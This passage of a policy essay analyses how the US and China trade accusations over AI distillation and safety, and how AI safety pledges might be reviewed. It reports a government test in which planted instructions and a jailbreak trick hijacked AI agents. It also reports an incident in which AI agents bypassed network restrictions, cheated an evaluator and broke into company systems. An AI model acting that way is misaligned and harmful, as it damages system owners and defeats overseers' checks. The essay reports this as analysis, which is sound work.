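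As CSET points out, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but they don't make clear what the ministry would consider wrong. It never said whether a company may use fake accounts to collect another company's outputs, which was the main American complaint. Until the two governments agree on that, the United States is asking China to comply with a norm that China hasn't accepted. They had a similar disagreement over commercial hacking before their 2015 commitment.

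### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI, and CISA, which protects civilian computer networks, made the most detailed American accusation so far. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, they named six Chinese companies and listed which American models each had allegedly targeted. They described how the companies had routed their requests and said teams had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They also called distillation the core of how these companies build models, rather than just a supplement to their own work.

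The Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded by calling on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The Ministry of Commerce gave a longer answer on 9 September, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and said the United States was seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

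The Next Web notes that the foreign ministry did not address any of the specific allegations, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have done so. This silence is only weak evidence that the companies were guilty. A government might well avoid the details because it knew the allegations were true, or because it thought they were false and did not want a public argument with American intelligence agencies a few weeks before a summit.

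Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the general charge of "industrial-scale" distillation to its English-language readers but left out the company names and the alleged methods. The *People's Daily* treated American human rights criticism similarly, but one article for foreign readers is too little to establish a pattern. Researchers could easily look for a pattern in the domestic press.

### Talks in the same months

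China's replies were partly conciliatory. In April, Guo asked for more technological exchange between the two countries. The July statement called for more dialogue on AI, and on 9 September the Ministry of Commerce said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States. The two governments held talks while the accusations continued.

| 2026 | Accusations and pressure | Cooperation |
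|---|---|---|
| April | White House memorandum and State Department cable | |
| May | | Leaders agree in Beijing to new talks on AI safety |
| July | Charge against Kimi K3, with a threat of sanctions | |
| September | Advisory by three US agencies, Chinese threat of countermeasures | First AI dialogue, then agreement on further dialogue and an incident channel |
| November | New US limits on China's access to advanced chips | Leaders discuss AI in Shenzhen |

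Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed at the Beijing summit in May to hold talks, before the worst of the quarrel. The July and September accusations therefore cannot have caused that decision, but they did not stop the talks from going ahead.

The first dialogue took place during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce announced it on 24 September, 16 days after the American advisory. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The two men were also negotiating over tariffs, so both governments had reasons unrelated to AI to keep the meeting civil.

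President Xi was visiting Washington that week. The governments announced afterwards that they would establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps towards cooperation important. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the talks with President Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails.

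The incident channel is meant to let each government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. This is almost the opposite of shaming, because the government with the problem speaks up first and in private. Using the channel should therefore be less humiliating than answering a public accusation. But a government may still hesitate to tell a rival that one of its companies has lost control of a model, especially if it thinks the rival might publish the warning. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

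### What came of the November round

American officials gave rather different impressions of the talks on 10 November. Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio described conversations "at a technical level" in which each side had heard the other's perspective, and said there was nothing to announce.

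Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts what the two leaders said about AI that day.

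The next day, Bessent announced a more definite result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account includes Xi's general appeal for human control but not this agreement. Xi may have agreed to it informally, or each government may have publicized only the part of the conversation it liked. In any case, a commitment that only one side has described is weak evidence of what the other side will do.

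It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Rubio's "technical level" conversations may have been that round or only preparation for it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Criticism about safety

The American government has also criticized Chinese models as unsafe. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. Its testers planted malicious instructions to see whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) would follow them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the American models tested. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek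 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

A target that sincerely wanted to know whether its rival was right could check an accusation like this much more easily than one about fake accounts. Researchers in any country can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, so they don't have to trust the US government's motives. But the evidence about distillation is mostly in the private records of American companies and intelligence agencies.

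But the US government presented the evaluation as a warning rather than friendly technical advice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why it was dangerous to rely on foreign AI. The testers also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with whether an agent can be hijacked. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the main purpose was to discourage the use of Chinese models, even if every number was correct.

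Bessent also mixed safety and competition in a November interview. He praised the agreement on military AI, but also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. China could not satisfy this criticism by making its models safer, because the remedy he proposed was an American lead.

In their replies on distillation, Chinese officials accused the United States of hegemony, smears, sanctions and monopolizing computing power, but did not accuse any American company of building unsafe models. On 16 November, Mao Ning criticized American diplomacy rather than how American companies develop AI. When reporters asked her about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, she said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles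 in AI, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

There is therefore too little evidence to show how Washington responds when Beijing criticizes its safety practices. China complained more clearly about chip restrictions, but the United States did not ease them. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and included overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Washington considers the restrictions important to its security, so it would probably have kept them no matter which country complained.

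### Does the theory explain the replies?

China denied the accusations, accused the United States of doing the same thing, and talked about hegemony. Terman's theory predicts that a target will answer a rival this way. China replied similarly to the 2014 hacking charges and to U.S. criticism of its treatment of people in Xinjiang.

However, almost any government might deny that its most admired companies had stolen their technology. Chinese officials have presented the country's AI industry as proof of its self-reliance, so admitting to large-scale distillation would be embarrassing even if the accusation came from a neutral country such as Switzerland. In the decision rule discussed earlier, the cost of yielding (*k*) would then be high for every critic, not just for a rival. Distillation may also benefit the companies greatly (a large *b*), since it saves them time and computing power.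 Either would be enough to explain the refusal.

To isolate the effect of rivalry, we would need the same accusation from a state on good terms with China, or the same American accusation against a company in an allied country. Suppose a French company had used thousands of fake accounts to train its models on Claude's answers, and Washington had complained publicly. If the French government promised to investigate, the contrast would suggest that rivalry affected China's response. If it also denied everything and pointed to the pirated books, the Chinese replies would look like the ordinary behaviour of a government defending its industry. I know of no such case.

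The threat of sanctions makes the replies even harder to interpret. In July, the Ministry of Commerce was answering a question about both distillation and threatened investigations and sanctions. In September, it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry may have been trying to deter sanctions more than to defy criticism, in which case it might have answered a purely verbal complaint more mildly. The American threats also gave China a reason to take the accusations seriously, so if it makes concessions later, criticism may not be the cause.

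The subject of the dispute matters too. When a Chinese company distils an American model, it gains and the American company loses, so the two countries' interests are opposed. Their interests in safety partly overlap, because a Chinese model that helps criminals attack computer networks can harm China as well, and the Chinese government might want to fix it regardless of who found the problem. China may therefore be more receptive to American criticism about safety than its replies on distillation suggest. But American officials have made safety and competition so hard to separate that Beijing may distrust both kinds of criticism equally.

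The talks are perhaps more surprising than the denials. When the United States charged Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, China suspended the two countries' cybersecurity working group. In 2026, China held its first AI dialogue with the United States about two weeks after American agencies named six Chinese companies. China may have been less offended this time because the agencies issued an advisory instead of criminal charges. It also had more to lose by walking out, because a state visit was days away and the two countries were negotiating tariff reductions on about $30 billion of goods.

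Defiant language therefore did not stop the two governments from cooperating on other AI issues. But neither government has announced any Chinese concession on distillation in these talks. The dialogue and the incident channel address shared risks, and neither requires China to admit that its companies did anything wrong. They are not evidence that the public quarrel improved either side's behavior.

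### Did Chinese developers change their conduct?

A government's reply may not reflect what companies do. Chinese developers could stop using fake accounts without announcing it, and the government could privately tell them to stop while denying they had ever used them. American officials believed something like this happened with commercial hacking after the 2014 charges.

None of the public exchanges in 2026 provides good evidence of such a change. Anthropic had accused three laboratories in February, and by September the three American agencies were accusing six companies, so American officials probably did not think the problem had gone away. But the agencies may have been describing conduct from before the April memorandum, or they may have found more cases because they were looking harder. The longer list therefore does not show that criticism led Chinese companies to distill more than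 they otherwise would have.

A fall in the number of suspicious accounts would also be hard to interpret, because the laboratories might simply have become better at hiding. Suppose Chinese laboratories conduct 20 million unauthorized exchanges with an American model every six months. If the share that the American company detects drops from 80% to 40%, its count will fall from 16 million to 8 million, even though the laboratories are conducting as many exchanges as before.

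Even if distillation really fell, shame might have little to do with it. Fudan University's essay cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information in early April to detect and stop unauthorized distillation. If these companies have become better at blocking fake accounts, Chinese developers may distil less because it is harder.

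## What the evidence suggests for reviewing AI pledges

The dispute over distillation was mostly about theft, so it is a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond if the other caught it breaking a safety pledge. Because no pledge-and-review treaty on AI exists yet, any forecast must rely on research into human rights, climate policy and arms control.

Suppose both governments have joined such a treaty. Each has pledged that developers in its country will test every frontier model before release for whether it could help criminals break into computer networks. One company releases its model without the test. A critic asks that company's government to have the test done within a month and to restrict the model if it fails. The request is always the same, but it may come from the rival government, either publicly or privately, from an aligned government, or from an international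 scientific panel.

### If the company is Chinese

| Who asks | Likely response | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, in public | Denial and a countercharge, perhaps a quiet test later | China's replies to the hacking and distillation accusations | High for the denial, low for the test |
| A state on good terms with China | A polite promise | Terman and Voeten's UPR study | Moderate that it does a little better than Washington |
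| A scientific panel | A milder reply that disputes the details | Gruffydd-Jones's experiment with the African Union | Moderate that the public resents it less, low that the test happens |
| The United States, in private | Questions to the company, perhaps a test without any admission | South Korea's plant, the Krasnoyarsk radar, the 2015 hacking commitment | Low |

Public denial is the most likely of these predictions to hold. But a missed test is less disgraceful than theft and may take only a few weeks to fix. If the company expects to pass, the government gains very little by refusing (a small *b* in the decision rule discussed earlier), and what it would lose by yielding may be the only obstacle to agreement. Beijing might then refuse Washington in public and agree in private. If the company skipped the test because it expected to fail, Beijing has a stronger reason to refuse everyone.

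A friendly critic may have only a modest advantage. The average target in the UPR accepts 56% of the most demanding requests. If China behaved like that average target, it might accept 64% of such requests from a critic one standard deviation friendlier than average and 48% from a critic one standard deviation less friendly. If it then carried out 55% of the requests it accepted and 19% of the rest, as in UPR Info's count, it would act on about 42% of the friendly critic's requests and 36% of the unfriendly critic's. The 16-point gap in acceptance would shrink to about six points in action. This rough calculation assumes that follow-through depends only on whether the government accepted the request, not on who made it.

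China has given the UN's new scientific panel on AI a fairly warm welcome. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in early 2026, China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted the panel's warnings about deceptive AI behaviour without objection. But those warnings concerned AI in general, and Beijing might be less welcoming if the panel criticized a Chinese company. A panel might also avoid a backlash without achieving anything else, like the African Union in Gruffydd-Jones's experiment.

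A private request is easy to ignore because no audience sees the refusal. The United States also had leverage in all three disputes that support this forecast. The planned US-China incident channel is a poor place for accusations because either government might stop volunteering bad news if the other used the channel to complain.

The wider US-China AI dialogue may be a better place to raise the missing test. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, so an American official could ask about it as part of a routine comparison. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

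### If the company is American

| Who asks | Likely response | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, in public | Dismissal, with a reference to China's own record | American replies to Chinese complaints about chip restrictions | Moderate for the dismissal, low for the effect on voters |
| US allies | A hearing, perhaps a test arranged as a technical matter | Terman and Voeten's UPR study | Low to moderate |
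| The UN panel | Refusal to recognize its authority | The American vote against appointing its members | High for the government, low for the company |
| China, in private | Questions to the company and little else | The American refusal to dismantle the Thule radar | Very low |

These forecasts are less certain because researchers have mostly studied the United States as a critic. Tingley and Tomz's climate experiment is perhaps the most useful evidence. In their scenario, foreign criticism reduced approval most for a government that had only partly kept its promise, which resembles a government that tested most AI models but missed one. But Americans might react quite differently to a complaint from China alone, and none of the experiments discussed earlier tested their reaction to a Chinese critic.

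Under Terman's theory, allies make better critics, but most American allies depend on the United States more than it depends on them, so a warning from Japan or Britain may be credible and still carry little leverage. Because the UPR results average over many pairs of states, they may exaggerate how much a superpower listens to a smaller ally. Allies would have more influence if they bought a lot of the company's software and could make the test a condition of using it in their public services.

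The American government would almost certainly reject a finding by the UN panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and even a flawless investigation would not resolve that objection.

The company might still cooperate. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests had bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an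 independent evaluator. Both companies thus published facts that a panel could use, whatever Washington thought of the panel. But the brief made no recommendations, so it does not show how OpenAI would respond to a demand.

### Who could act as reviewer

No existing body looks neutral to both governments, and none has the job of deciding whether a state has kept an AI pledge.

The network of national AI safety institutes has the most relevant skills, since it brings together government bodies that evaluate models. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AISI, 2026). Six of the others have defence pacts with the United States, and China is not a member. Beijing could easily dismiss a finding by this group as an American accusation backed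 by US allies.

For a breach by an American company, the network may be the best forum, because the United States is a member and most of the criticism would come from friendly states. But its members have moved away from anything that sounds like policing, and have renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator.

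The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more acceptable to China than to the United States. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, and write annual reports and shorter briefs on non-military AI. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the reports are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the UN does not review or approve the findings. This independence makes the panel fast and hard to block. The main UN climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. But governments could disown an AI panel finding at once, which is harder to do with a climate summary they have approved.

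The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points to two other weaknesses. The panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the resolution that created the panel did not say how to set its working methods. A government accused of a breach would probably challenge the panel's procedure before disputing the facts, so the panel would need to publish clear rules first, as Britain has urged.

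The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes research on AI risks. Its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China. These nominees give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. The United States declined to back this edition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that discredited him would damage both.

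China's only formal ally is North Korea, whose record as a critic in the UPR inspires little confidence. But China has many friendlier partners. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed up when China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Few of China's partners are likely to have the staff and computing power to test a frontier model themselves, but they could still ask Beijing to act on someone else's test. Singapore might be a useful go-between, since it belongs to the testing network but has no defence pact with Washington.

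### Four choices about how to criticize

**Neutral or aligned critics.** If neutral critics mainly avoid harm and aligned critics win somewhat more promises, a treaty could have a neutral technical body establish what happened and a friendly state ask for the remedy. Bapat and colleagues found that sanctions work better with an international institution behind them, which offers some support for this. But sanctions do material damage, and an institution may help simply by stopping other countries from trading with the target.

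**Specific findings.** Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the panel's preliminary report leaves the people who develop AI out of its definition of AI, apparently to be neutral. Such wording may avoid offending governments, but it doesn't identify anything for them to correct. By contrast, the charge over the Krasnoyarsk radar concerned one building and one treaty clause. Editors at the *People's Daily* also seem to have found detailed criticism harder to dismiss.

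Evidence from the UPR seems to favor vague requests, because governments accept them more often than specific ones. But governments can accept a vague request without doing anything, so specific requests may still be worth making. The critic could state the facts exactly, naming the model, the release date and the missing test, and leave the government some choice about the remedy.

Blaming a company or a decision rather than a nation may reduce backlash, though the evidence is mixed. Blaming China's leaders instead of its people seemed to remove the backlash in Gruffydd-Jones's survey, and Shevardnadze could blame earlier leaders for the Soviet radar. But when the United States named companies in 2026, Beijing still took the accusations as an attack on the nation's achievements.

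Criticizing the decision to release the model before the test may be safer. That doesn't question the company's technical success, and it lets the government step in as the authority enforcing its own rule. This is a guess from a few cases, but an experiment could test it fairly cheaply by showing respondents the same complaint aimed at a nation, a company or a release date.

Both sides could make concessions at once, as in the 2015 hacking commitment, which bound both governments equally. In the hypothetical case, the two governments could announce on the same day that each would run the missing test on its newest model, which would let the target comply without appearing to obey.

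The drawback is that the government that kept its pledge would have to do extra work because the other broke one. If this happened often, each government might hold back routine compliance to have something to trade. The treaty could reduce the problem by scheduling joint tests in advance, so that neither government had to break a pledge to get a test.

At a Brookings Institution event in October, American experts suggested starting smaller. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan thought technical exchanges could improve safety without requiring both sides to accept binding limits. James Andrew Lewis rejected arms control as a model for now, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate over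 them. If Lewis is right, a full exchange of concessions may have to wait until the governments agree on what the test measures.

### Where a review could go wrong

Aligned states dislike criticizing their friends, so in a voluntary system they would probably offer mainly praise. The treaty could require that reviewers be chosen by lot and that each answer a fixed question, such as whether the company ran the test. A friendly government could then tell the state it criticized that the rules had left it no choice. But this would also weaken the signal, because a government that has to comment reveals much less about how strongly it feels.

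The rival may also hold the only evidence. Anyone with access to a model can test how dangerous it is, but proof that a company skipped its own test may lie in internal messages that only the rival's spies have read. If a panel repeated the accusation without showing the evidence, it would be using its own reputation to vouch for an intelligence agency's claim. It would do better to treat the accusation as a reason to investigate, for example by asking every developer with a recent release for its test records, which would protect the source and treat all the companies alike. A company could forge its records, but a later test of the model might expose the forgery.

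Critics have already attacked the UN panel's neutrality on several grounds. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained when the Assembly appointed its members, because it believed Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions. Four days after the brief on OpenAI came out, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, so a Chinese official could call the panel soft on American developers while an American official called it a threat to them.

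A rival's support can also embarrass a neutral body. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee considered a Russian draft resolution that dealt partly with support for the panel. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says the full Assembly will consider the draft in December. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Norway and Switzerland voted against it, although earlier in the year both had joined a statement welcoming the panel.

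Russia's sponsorship may have discouraged some governments from supporting the draft, but the opponents gave other reasons. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Even so, a divided vote makes the panel easier to portray as one bloc's project.

Finally, the critic may be addressing other countries rather than the target, as the State Department did in its April cable. Reviewers can check for this by asking whether the critic has requested something the target could do. Such a campaign might still lead to a test if enough customers refused to buy the model without one. The company would then be responding to lost sales, and the critic's identity would matter mainly through those customers' opinion of the critic.

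### How AI differs from human rights

An unsafe model can harm people far outside the country that made it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. This probably weakens the effect of the critic's identity, because a possible victim has an obvious and honest reason to complain. The climate experiments in the United States and Brazil are consistent with this, though neither was conclusive. Countries also do not compete over clean air as the United States and China compete over AI.

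In that competition, a country that delays loses ground to its rival. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. A month's delay helps the rival just as much if a friend or a scientific panel asked for it, so the race mainly raises *b*, which makes the target less willing to give way to any critic. The race strengthens the effect of identity in only one way, which is that it gives the rival a selfish motive to complain whether or not the danger is real. Joint tests would ease both problems because they would delay both countries equally.

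The identity of the accusing state matters more when its evidence is secret. People who cannot check an accusation have to judge the accuser, and governments have good reason to hide how they learned about a skipped test. The effect should be weaker for models that anyone can download and test. But these models also leave less time for quiet diplomacy, because the developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. A month of private talks may therefore do more harm than good.

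It is harder to say whether the involvement of companies weakens or strengthens the effect of the critic's identity. Critics of human rights abuses usually accuse a government's own police, courts or prisons. A government can discipline a private company with less embarrassment, and the company may run a test to reassure its customers no matter who asked for it. Both should weaken the effect. But it could be just as strong if the government treats the company as a symbol of national success. The two governments would probably find it much easier to discuss a skipped test at a little-known start-up than one at DeepSeek or OpenAI.
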